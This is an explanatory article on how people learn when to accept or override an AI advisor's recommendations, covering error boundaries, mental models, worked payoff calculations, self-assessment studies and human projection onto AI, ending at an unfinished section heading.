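# How people learn when to trust or override an AI advisor

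## The AI advisor, its error boundary and the user's mental model

A doctor discharging a patient must decide whether to enrol him in a special outpatient programme, which is expensive and makes sense only for patients who would otherwise soon be back in hospital. A computer system predicts whether he will return within 30 days and recommends for or against enrolling him, but the doctor makes the final choice. Suppose the system is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. A doctor who knows this can follow the recommendation for most patients and use her own judgment for the rest. If she knows only that the system is right nine times out of ten, she can't tell which recommendations to override.

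In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used this example to introduce what they call AI-advised human decision making, in which an AI recommends an action and a person decides. Lenders, recruiters and judges also use such systems. The hope is for complementary performance, where the person and AI together do better than either would alone, but this isn't guaranteed. If the doctor accepts every recommendation, the pair does only as well as the AI, and if she ignores them all, it does only as well as she would alone. To do better than both, she has to choose well which recommendations to accept and which to override, and one way to do that is to know where the system tends to fail.

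### Error boundary and mental model

The decision is rarely a single event. Bansal and colleagues describe it as a loop of four steps, which the doctor goes through with each new patient:

1. A case arrives, written *x*: a patient with an age, a blood pressure and so on.
2. The AI recommends an action, *h(x)*, possibly a wrong one.
3. The person decides, either accepting the recommendation or overriding it.
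4. A reward follows. It depends on the decision, on the action that would have been best (which nobody could see at the time) and on other costs, such as the time the decision took.

The total reward over all rounds measures how well the doctor and the system perform together. In the fourth step, the doctor can also learn a little from each outcome about when to follow the system.

The error boundary is the division of cases into those the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Formally it is a function *f* that takes a case and the AI's recommendation for it, and returns T (true) if the recommendation is the correct action and F (false) if it isn't:

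*f* : (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}

On a chart with age along one side and blood pressure up the other, the F cases of the readmission system fill one corner. (The notation is a little loose in use. When Bansal and colleagues write out a particular boundary, they give the formula for the errors, here "age = young and blood pressure = low", and call that *f* as well.)

The error boundary is easily confused with the decision boundary, which in machine learning is the line between cases a classifier answers one way and cases it answers the other. The readmission system's decision boundary separates the patients it would enrol from those it would leave out. Among young patients with low blood pressure, it may recommend enrolling some and not others, and be wrong about all of them. A doctor could therefore predict every recommendation and still not know which ones to override.

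The doctor can't see *f*, so she relies on a mental model, which here means a set of beliefs about which patients the system will get right. In its simplest form the model is also a function, *m* : *x′* → {T, F}, where *x′* stands for the features of the case that the person can see. These need not be the features the AI uses. The doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his pills, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the system may have the latest test results and trends that she hasn't looked at. If two patients look identical to the doctor but differ in something that only the system takes into account, it may be right about one and wrong about the other. However much she practices, no rule based on what she sees will separate them. A yes-or-no *m* is also a simplification. Bansal and colleagues note that a richer model might hold a probability for each case and use the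 AI's answer and its stated confidence.

Where *m* and *f* disagree, the doctor can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, because *m* is T where *f* is F. Under-reliance is overriding a correct one. Over-reliance puts a wrong decision into effect, whereas under-reliance may only waste time if the doctor works through the case and reaches the answer the system recommended, though she may also reach a worse one. A doctor can also make both errors. For example, she may have noticed that blood pressure matters but linked it to the wrong age group, and so distrust the system on *old* patients with low blood pressure. A simple count of how often she overrides the system could still look normal.

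### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a mental model is older than AI advisors of this sort. Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes people solving arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. Only one of the three types of calculator he studied needed clearing before a new problem, but his subjects cleared all of them, often pressing the key several times because, they said, you never know whether it has registered. Norman concluded that people's models of devices are incomplete, unstable and usually wrong in technical detail, but work well enough, and that people will happily do extra physical work to keep a rule simple. Overriding an AI advisor can serve the same purpose. A doctor who rechecks every young patient, whatever their blood pressure, does more work than necessary but can follow a simpler rule.

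Norman also insisted on distinguishing a person's mental model from the researcher's picture of it. The distinction matters here because experimenters can't observe *m* directly. They infer people's beliefs from whether they accept or override the AI's advice.

That inference is shaky because choices depend on more than beliefs. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour. Trust leads to reliance through an intention, which other factors can block. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes too much effort. In this scheme, *m* belongs with the beliefs that shape trust, while accepting or overriding is the behaviour that comes last. A doctor who overrides may doubt the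 system, or she may be very sure of her own judgement.

Lee and See had autopilots and plant controllers in mind, and their examples include both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. The error boundary raises the problem of what the review calls specificity, which is how closely trust follows the function in use and the situation. Trust can match what a system can do overall and still be too coarse if it doesn't change with either. The doctor who trusts the readmission system "90%" has an accurate overall impression but very low specificity.

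Knowing when a system errs is also different from knowing how it works. A doctor who can explain the statistics behind the readmission system might never have noticed its errors on young patients with low blood pressure, while a colleague who noticed them at once might not know the cause. Research on mental models of AI has often focused on how systems work. In *Tell Me More*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) gave 62 people a music recommender to use over five days. Everyone learned the controls, and about half also got a 15-minute explanation of how the program judges which artists are similar. The people who got the explanation scored higher on a comprehension test on both the first and last days. Neither group's scores improved significantly over the five days. Yet among the people without the explanation, the average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point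 scale.

A short lesson can evidently improve people's knowledge of a mechanism, and their confidence is poor evidence of that knowledge. But the test in the recommender study measured whether people could choose the action that would steer the program towards a given goal, not whether they could predict which songs it would get wrong. A song recommendation is also hardly right or wrong apart from the listener's own taste. The study therefore doesn't show whether people who understand a mechanism can predict its failures.

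Bansal and colleagues asked what makes an error boundary easy or hard to learn. They proposed that this might depend on the boundary's parsimony (how simply it can be described) and its stochasticity (how unpredictable the errors remain even to someone who knows the best available rule). To test this, they needed a task in which they could set the error boundary themselves.

### The assembly-line game

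A hospital is a bad place for such a test. The experimenter can't dictate where a working system fails, and the results may largely reflect how much experience each doctor has. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, therefore introduced a web-based game called CAJA, which *Beyond Accuracy* uses as well. The player stands at an imaginary assembly line and has to decide whether each passing object is defective. An AI named Marvin recommends a label. The player sees features such as the object's shape, colour and size, but not its contents, and then either accepts the recommendation or presses a button marked "compute", which always supplies the correct label. The payoffs are these:

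| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

Choosing "Compute" earns nothing because it represents doing the job oneself, which gives the right answer but takes time. The heavy penalty for accepting a wrong label simulates a high-stakes decision.

The experimenter picks a hidden formula, such as "blue and square". In the simplest version of the game, Marvin errs on every object that fits the formula and on no others. Some features are easier to notice than others, so different players get formulas with the same form but different features, such as "red and square" or "blue and circle". The experimenter can also add visible features, make the errors less regular, or change the formula halfway through to imitate a software update, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) did in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*.

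The true labels are random, so the player can't learn to identify defective objects by their appearance and can only learn when Marvin errs.

The payoffs reinforce this. In the version that Bansal (2021), in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, describes, Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, and players know both this figure and the payoffs in advance. Accepting everything then earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, which is also what computing everything earns. Knowing the accuracy is worth nothing without knowing where the errors lie. To see what a half-right mental model is worth, take 100 objects of which 20 are blue squares, all of them mislabelled by Marvin, and 30 are blue but not square. (The split is invented for illustration; the payoffs are the game's.)

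| What the player overrides | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | $0.00 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | $0.00 |
| All blue objects | 50 | 0 | $2.00 |
| Only the small blue squares (10 of the 20) | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| All blue squares | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

The player who distrusts Marvin's advice on all blue objects misjudges Marvin on 30 objects, while the player who distrusts it only on small blue squares misjudges Marvin on 10. The first player still earns more, because a needless override forfeits 4 cents and accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents.

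Marvin's errors come from a formula rather than a trained model, so the results are about people and do not depend on how good AI was in 2019. Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To remove spam, Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers. Some of these may have been trying but failing to learn the boundary, so the remaining scores are probably somewhat higher than an ordinary player's would be.

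The game's largest omission is human expertise. A good doctor can sometimes see that a recommendation is absurd without any theory of the system's weak spots. Bansal's dissertation acknowledges that a mental model of the AI becomes indispensable when the person has no quick and effective way to check its answer, and the game is an extreme case of this. The game also gives the player no private information. In the experiments of *Beyond Accuracy*, Marvin has access to every feature the player can see and possibly more, so no player is ever in the position of the doctor who knows about the pills.

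The player also learns the result at once, whereas the doctor waits up to a month. Even then, if a patient she enrolled stays out of hospital, she can't tell whether the programme helped him or he never needed it. Overriding is also much safer in the game, because "Compute" is never wrong and its price never changes. A doctor who sets a recommendation aside has only her own judgement to rely on, and for some patients that judgement may be worse than the system's.

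## Work out when overriding the AI pays

"Compute" always earns zero in the assembly-line game, so a player only has to work out whether accepting a recommendation will earn more than zero on average. Call the chance that Marvin is right about the object *p*. Accepting brings the gain with probability *p* and the loss with probability 1 − *p*, so it pays when

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss > 0

which rearranges to

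*p* > loss / (gain + loss)

With a gain of 4 cents and a loss of 16, the threshold is 16/20, or 80%. A player should therefore override a recommendation that is 75% likely to be right, even though this means rejecting a correct answer three times out of four.

The *p* in this rule is Marvin's accuracy over all the objects that the player can't tell apart, which may differ a lot from its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 objects, 20 are blue squares, all mislabelled, and 30 are blue but not square. To a player who has noticed only that colour matters, these are 50 blue objects, and Marvin is right about 30 of them, or 60%. She should override all 50. Thirty of those overrides are needless, but she can't do better until she notices that shape matters too.

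### What a mental model is worth

In the example with the blue squares, a player with a perfect mental model earned an average of 3.2 cents per object, and one who missed half the AI's errors earned 1.6. A player who catches every error but also overrides a quarter of the correct labels earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 cents. She earns more than the player who misses half the errors, even though she misjudges twice as many objects, because an accepted error costs four times as much as a needless override.

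This ranking depends on the payoffs. Suppose a wrong label cost only 4 cents, which lowers the threshold to 50%:

| Player's mental model | Cents per object, loss of 16 | Cents per object, loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None: accepts everything | 0 | 2.4 |
| Perfect | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Misses half the errors | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Catches all errors, overrides a quarter of the right labels | 2.4 | 2.4 |

At the lower stakes, the over-cautious player earns no more than someone who knows nothing about Marvin's errors and accepts everything. The player who overrides all blue objects earns less, at 2.0 cents. Perfect knowledge adds only 0.8 cents to what blind acceptance earns, compared with 3.2 cents in the original game. Anyone planning to teach users about an AI's errors should do this calculation first, because it shows the most the teaching could be worth.

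### When the person can be wrong too

The doctor has no "compute" button, so she has to weigh the readmission system's accuracy against her own. If we ignore for now the effort of working out her own answer, and assume that a wrong decision does the same harm whoever made it, the sizes of the gain and loss don't affect her choice. She should accept the system's recommendation whenever the system is more likely than she is to be right about this patient, so even a doubtful recommendation can be worth following. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, objected to interfaces that encourage people to doubt an AI whenever its confidence is low, because the person's own chance of being right may be even lower. They designed displays that compare the two.

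Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of cases are of a common kind and 20% are of a rare kind. The AI is right on 90% of the common cases and half of the rare ones, while the person is right on 75% of each.

| Who decides | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Person alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| AI on common cases, person on rare ones | 90% | 75% | 87% |
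| Person on common cases, AI on rare ones | 75% | 50% | 70% |

The last column weights each kind of case by how often it occurs, so the third row is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87. With a correct mental model, the pair scores 5 points higher than the AI alone. With a reversed model, the person trusts the AI only on the cases where it is weak, and the pair scores 12 points lower than the AI alone and also lower than the person alone. The harm is larger than the benefit because a person with the reversed model gives up the AI's advantage on four cases out of five.

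A person who suspects that the AI has a weak spot but isn't sure where may do best to accept everything. If she thinks her mental model has a chance *q* of being correct and is otherwise backwards, she can expect to be right in 87*q* + 70(1 − *q*) per cent of cases. That beats the 82% she would get by accepting everything only if *q* is above about 71%. A vague model does less harm, because if she overrides the AI on all the rare cases and on some common ones, she is still right more often than the AI as long as she overrides fewer than about two in five of the common cases.

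The benefit also depends on how good the person is. With the AI unchanged, and a person equally accurate on both kinds of case:

| Person's accuracy | Better of the two alone | Pair with a correct mental model | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 82% (AI) | 82% | none |
| 60% | 82% (AI) | 84% | 2 points |
| 75% | 82% (AI) | 87% | 5 points |
| 85% | 85% (person) | 89% | 4 points |
| 95% | 95% (person) | 95% | none |

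In the top and bottom rows, one party is more accurate on every type of case. The person who is right 45% of the time should accept the AI's advice even on the rare cases where it is no better than a coin toss, because she is worse than that. The person who is right 95% of the time should override the AI even where it is at its best. Knowing the AI's error boundary perfectly would not change any of their decisions.

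But "everywhere" has to include every group of cases that the person can recognise, and an average can hide exceptions. The doctor who is right only 45% of the time overall may be nearly always right about patients she knows don't take their pills, so her judgement can still add something in those cases.

### The cost of checking

Reaching one's own answer also takes time and effort, and this is a legitimate reason to accept advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give a rule that includes it. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −β. Solving the case oneself costs λ, whatever the result, and the person gets it right with probability *a*. The two options are then worth, on average:

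- Accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)β
- Solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

If effort carries no penalty, λ is zero and the rule reduces to comparing *p* with *a*. The rule also applies to the game. In units of 4 cents, a wrong label costs 4, so β = 4. Computing uses up the whole reward for a correct label, so λ = 1, and "Compute" is never wrong, so *a* = 1. The threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80%, as before.

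Working through a record takes effort, so the doctor should accept some AI recommendations that are less likely to be right than she is. Effort lowers the threshold for accepting a recommendation most when mistakes do little harm. Suppose she is right 85% of the time and the effort of working through a record offsets 0.3 of the value of a correct decision. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct decision does good (β = 1), she should accept any recommendation that is at least 70% likely to be right. If a mistake does five times as much harm (β = 5), the threshold rises to 80%, so she should check a recommendation with a 75% chance of being right that she would have accepted in the first case.

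Effort also changes what the person who is right 95% of the time should do. With β = 1 and λ = 0.2 her threshold is 85%, so she should accept on the common cases, where the AI is 90% accurate, and solve the rare ones herself. Knowing the error boundary is useful again because she can use it to decide where to save effort. The same is true in the assembly-line game, where "Compute" is at least as accurate as Marvin on every object and a mental model is valuable only because computing has a price. Effort doesn't make this knowledge useful to the person who is right 45% of the time, because the AI is better everywhere and effort is one more reason to accept.

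A person may therefore be sensible to accept advice that is less reliable than her own judgement. This complicates the study of over-reliance, which experimenters usually measure by counting how many wrong recommendations people accept. In the example, a doctor who accepts the AI's advice on every common case will be wrong on one in ten, and each of those errors counts as over-reliance even though she had no better policy.

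The rule assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case, takes the AI's stated confidence as its true chance of being right, and picks whichever option is worth more. Using a separate *a* for each group of cases relaxes the first assumption. The third is more doubtful, partly because people may misjudge how much effort an AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI on 20% of easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, but the actual rate of use was 38%. The experiment found no evidence that using it saved time or effort. Those participants were choosing whether to use an AI at all, which differs somewhat from choosing whether to accept or check advice already on the screen. Still, if people overestimate the saving there, they may also accept advice that would have been easy to check.

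### Judging one's own accuracy

To use the rule, a person has to estimate both the AI's accuracy on a case and their own. A doctor could understand the readmission system perfectly and still override it at the wrong times because she has misjudged her own accuracy.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied this with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. After the first six questions, on which the AI was right four times, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct:

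| Participants' estimate of their own score | Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

Participants who overestimated their score would have scored 67%, far higher than they did, if they had accepted every suggestion. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating their own competence leads people to rely too little on AI. They connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the reported tendency of the least competent people to overestimate themselves most.

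The link is weaker than the table suggests, because He and colleagues sorted people by the same six answers they used to calculate the accuracy figures. If two participants both guess that they got four right, but one got two and the other got five, the first goes in the top row and the second in the bottom row. Some of the gap in accuracy would therefore appear even if self-assessment had no influence on reliance. The estimates also cover answers given with the AI's help, so they don't directly measure *a*.

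He and colleagues also gave some participants a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their score and then took the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy dropped from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves, and rose only from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, which was not a statistically significant change. He and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the drop, which is that the tutorial left the underestimators feeling superior to the AI. Much of the drop may also be due to chance, since people selected for an unusually good first round tend to do worse in the next, with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy in the second round.

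People don't always think they are better than the AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants who had received no feedback expected an AI to beat them at trivia, and by a wider margin than they expected other people to. When people do think they are better, *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that underestimating the AI may contribute as much as overestimating themselves. These two errors call for different remedies, and a record of overrides alone won't show which one is responsible.

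In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem. Afterwards they estimated their own score, the score the AI would get alone, and the score they would have got without it.

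| Problems solved, out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| AI alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The last measured figure comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who took the same problems unaided, so the comparison in that row is rough. By these figures, participants overrated both themselves and the AI but ranked the two correctly. The AI's score is from 2024, and an estimate of 17.7 could be accurate or even too low for a stronger model. The finding that people overrate their own results may hold for longer, since it is about people. It appeared again in a second study of 452 people, even though Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessment.

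Strong performers overestimated their scores too. The best 22 participants in the first study solved 16 problems and believed they had solved 17.7. When Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results, the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared among people using AI, though some researchers think the effect is a statistical artefact anyway. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, which is another reason not to confuse knowing how a system works with knowing when to rely on it.

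Participants could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which is the more worrying result for deciding case by case. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong, so feeling sure would be a poor guide to when to override the AI.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to improve people's calibration, the match between their stated confidence and the share of answers they get right. In a test without AI, 241 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person got one of the three kinds of help or none. Asking people to think of reasons why they might be wrong improved their calibration, and so did showing them when they had been over- or underconfident. Letting them bet on their answers did not. People who got no help had the worst calibration,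 yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two improved groups rated theirs.

Ma and colleagues then gave the feedback to 57 people before they worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and compared them with 60 who got none. The trained group overrode fewer correct recommendations but did not accept fewer wrong ones. They also sided more often with the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's, but they already averaged 78% before seeing its advice, and the advice did not significantly raise that. The feedback session had also shown them the correct answers, which gave them extra practice at the task. The study is therefore stronger evidence that feedback improves people's income predictions than that it helps them choose between their own judgment and an AI's.

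A more direct approach is to measure the doctor's accuracy instead of asking her to guess it. This is hard to do from work she has already done with the AI, because two people can produce identical work with an AI's help and differ greatly in their ability to spot its errors (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). She would need to decide a set of past cases without seeing the AI's advice, and someone who knows the outcomes would score her decisions. Hiding the advice matters because seeing it changes how people rate themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, while they did too little to verify it.

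If the AI is more accurate on some kinds of cases than on others, each kind needs its own scores, based on a fair number of cases. Someone who is right 75% of the time will usually get 12 to 18 cases right out of 20, too wide a range to show whether she or an AI with 80% accuracy should decide.

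## Find out what users expect before they have experience

Once the hospital has measured the doctor's own accuracy, she still needs to know roughly how accurate the readmission system is for each kind of patient. On the system's first day, she hasn't yet seen whether any of its predictions were right, so she has to guess, and her experience with colleagues is the obvious guide. Junior doctors misjudge an 80-year-old with five diagnoses more often than a 25-year-old who looks well, so she may plan to check the system's advice about the older patient and accept it for the younger one. If the system's errors are all about young patients with low blood pressure, she will be checking the wrong patients.

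Weak spots of this kind are common enough to have a name, the "jagged frontier". Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Joshua Gans, who recounts the experiment in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), describes the errors as local and opaque, meaning that a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. A note in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Other researchers use "jagged" more narrowly, for AI that fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. For example, robots complete only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures in *Faster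 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), while AI agents' scores on software tasks are rising quickly.

The frontier is an error boundary that separates kinds of task rather than individual cases. For a new user, the important thing is where she assumes this boundary lies.

### Judging an AI like a colleague

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that before people have used an AI, they rely on what they know about other people and assume that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the AI. They call this human projection.

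One part of the idea is an "ability model", which assumes that each agent has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one. Exam boards make much the same assumptions when they score pupils.

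Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, a weak agent passes 60% and 10%, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the agent fails an easy task, the belief that it is strong becomes

0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.11

The other cases work the same way:

| The observer sees the agent | Chance of this if strong | Chance of this if weak | Belief that it is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
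|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | – | – | 50% | 35% |
| Fail an easy task | 5% | 40% | 11% | 16% |
| Fail a hard task | 40% | 90% | 31% | 25% |
| Pass an easy task | 95% | 60% | 61% | 41% |
| Pass a hard task | 60% | 10% | 86% | 53% |

(For failures to work this way, the strong agent's failure rate divided by the weak agent's has to rise with difficulty. Here it rises from 5/40 to 40/90. Dreyfuss and Raux's formal condition has this inequality the other way round, but the prediction they test is the one given here.)

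Nothing is wrong with this reasoning as long as "easy" and "hard" mean easy and hard for the agent in question. The other part of human projection is that people take these labels from human experience. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

When λ is 0, the person judges the AI without comparing it to a human, and when λ is 1, she treats it exactly like a human.

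Suppose a task's difficulty for humans doesn't affect how often the AI fails, so that a strong AI passes 77.5% of tasks of either kind and a weak one passes 35% (the averages of the rates above). A single failure on any task should then lower an observer's estimate of the probability that the AI is strong to 26%. An observer who projects overreacts to a failure that looks silly, lowering the estimate to 11%, and underreacts to one that looks forgivable, lowering it only to 31%.

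Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this a bias, because a new user knows almost nothing about how the AI works or what its developers trained it on, and human performance may be her best starting point. A user who ignored it and learned about each task separately would end up with more accurate beliefs but might take much longer to form them.

### Expectations about ChatGPT and school maths

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux gave adults online 414 multiple-choice problems from an international schools test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version). ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. A problem's difficulty for people was almost useless for predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it. ChatGPT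 failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including some that nearly everyone solved.

Other participants then guessed the chance that an answer was correct for each of ten problems. Of these participants, 911 guessed about ChatGPT and 222 about a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves first, which gave them a feel for its difficulty, and they earned money for accurate guesses.

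| | Guesses about a person | Guesses about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all problems | 64% | 80% |
| Easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |

Participants' average guess about ChatGPT's performance was only 2 points off, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Asking them only for an overall figure would have made them seem to understand the AI quite well.

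The same happened when participants saw a result. They guessed ChatGPT's chances on one hard problem, learned how it had done on another problem, and guessed again. The second guess rose about 13 points more when ChatGPT had solved a very hard problem than when it had solved a very easy one, and fell about 5 points more when it had failed a very easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. Both figures follow from the slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux fitted to the data. Difficulty clearly mattered less after a failure than after a success, although people usually have silly mistakes in mind when they talk about losing faith in an AI.

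Human difficulty had about half as much effect on guesses about ChatGPT as on guesses about people. One reading is that participants projected only partly. Another is that they projected fully but thought ChatGPT was better at maths, and a very able agent loses less when problems get harder. The usual formula from exam scoring, known as an item response model, shows how this works. If ability is *a* and difficulty is *d*, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)). Take an easy problem with *d* = −2 and a hard one with *d* = 1:

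| Perceived ability | Easy problem | Hard problem | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a typical person) | 88% | 27% | 61 points |
| 1.5 (an AI) | 97% | 62% | 35 points |

Both rows use the same human difficulties, so the AI's line is flatter only because its perceived ability is higher. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for this reading. Among the tenth of participants most optimistic about *people*, the effect of difficulty was nearly as small as it was for ChatGPT.

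*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* applies the same kind of formula directly to expectations. An item response model normally estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from people's scores. The researchers instead used guesses about scores to estimate the ability and difficulty that people *perceive*. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and guessed after each set how many they and a partner had got right. The partner was either another person or one of several language models, chosen to have similar accuracy. Without feedback, participants expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for a human partner.

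The model fitted participants' guesses better when it had a separate ability for each topic (art history, video games, cities and maths) than when it had one general ability, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they thought an AI's abilities were more closely linked than a person's, even after seeing the AI's scores. In fact, the links were about equally strong in both. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. A user with this bias who sees an AI do well on geography will expect too much of its maths.

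One result in the trivia study fits less well with projection. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set expected a human partner to do worse too, but hardly changed what they expected of an AI. The AI's high perceived ability may partly explain this too. People also project their choices, as well as their performance. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicting which options an AI would choose projected their own choices onto it about as much as onto other people. Their predictions about people were considerably more accurate, presumably because other people's choices are more like their own.

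### When projection leads to bad delegation

Wrong expectations do harm only if they change decisions. In the maths experiment, participants expected ChatGPT to beat the average person at every level of difficulty. Anyone who believes that would have reason to give the AI every problem, including the easy ones, where people did better.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct this. Imagine a manager who projects fully, knows how good her staff are, and tries an AI only on hard tasks. If it beats her staff, she concludes that it is more able than they are and must be better at easy tasks too. If it does worse, she concludes that it is less able and stops using it altogether. She never settles on using the AI for one kind of task and people for the other, even when that would earn the most.

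Their delegation experiment used two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder one, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 choices, half of them on each set, between a random person and the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Then they decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The success rates imply these results:

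| Who solves the easier ten | Who solves the harder ten | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 10.1 |
| AI | AI | 13.2 |
| People | AI | 14.4 |
| AI | People | 8.9 |

Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw the same AI presented as a "black box" and described in neutral, non-human terms. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the second presentation to weaken projection. Participants in the Morgan group were more likely than those in the black-box group to give the AI both sets of problems (34% vs. 15%) and less likely to make the best choice (55% vs. 73%).

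These percentages come from a second round of data collection, with groups of just 59 and 58 people, so the gap in over-adoption amounts to about 11 participants. In the preregistration, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) planned for 300 to 320 people and predicted that the black box would reduce over-adoption and increase best choices. In the first round, with 309 people, only the prediction about over-adoption held. Many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The finding about over-adoption therefore has better support than the one about best choices.

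It is also unclear what the presentation changed. People had lower expectations of the black box from the start, which alone could make them use it less. The difference in over-adoption remained after a statistical adjustment for those initial beliefs, so lower expectations are less likely to be the whole explanation. The name, logo, typing effect and wording all changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Giving every problem to the AI lowered the score by only 1.2 right answers out of 20, because the AI was not much worse than people on the easier problems.

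The third experiment switched from maths to parenting advice and focused on how reasonable a mistake looks rather than on difficulty. Dewey is a chatbot on ParentData, a website founded by the economist Emily Oster. It matches each question to an answer that people have already checked, so its typical failure is a sound answer to the wrong question. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake.

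Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failures in which parents rated both answers as equally useless but one as a much more understandable mistake. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from the chatbot, Dewey, followed by two failures, either both understandable or both odd. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the odd failures than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a list of articles, 39% of those who had seen odd failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in link choice is the more reliable result.

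It is harder to establish whether these parents were wrong to react this way. Dewey measures the similarity of texts in its own way, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an answer that looks far off to a person isn't a sign of a worse chatbot. But the experiment measured only the parents' reaction. It didn't test whether systems that make odd mistakes also make more mistakes, as some might.

### How one answer changes beliefs about another

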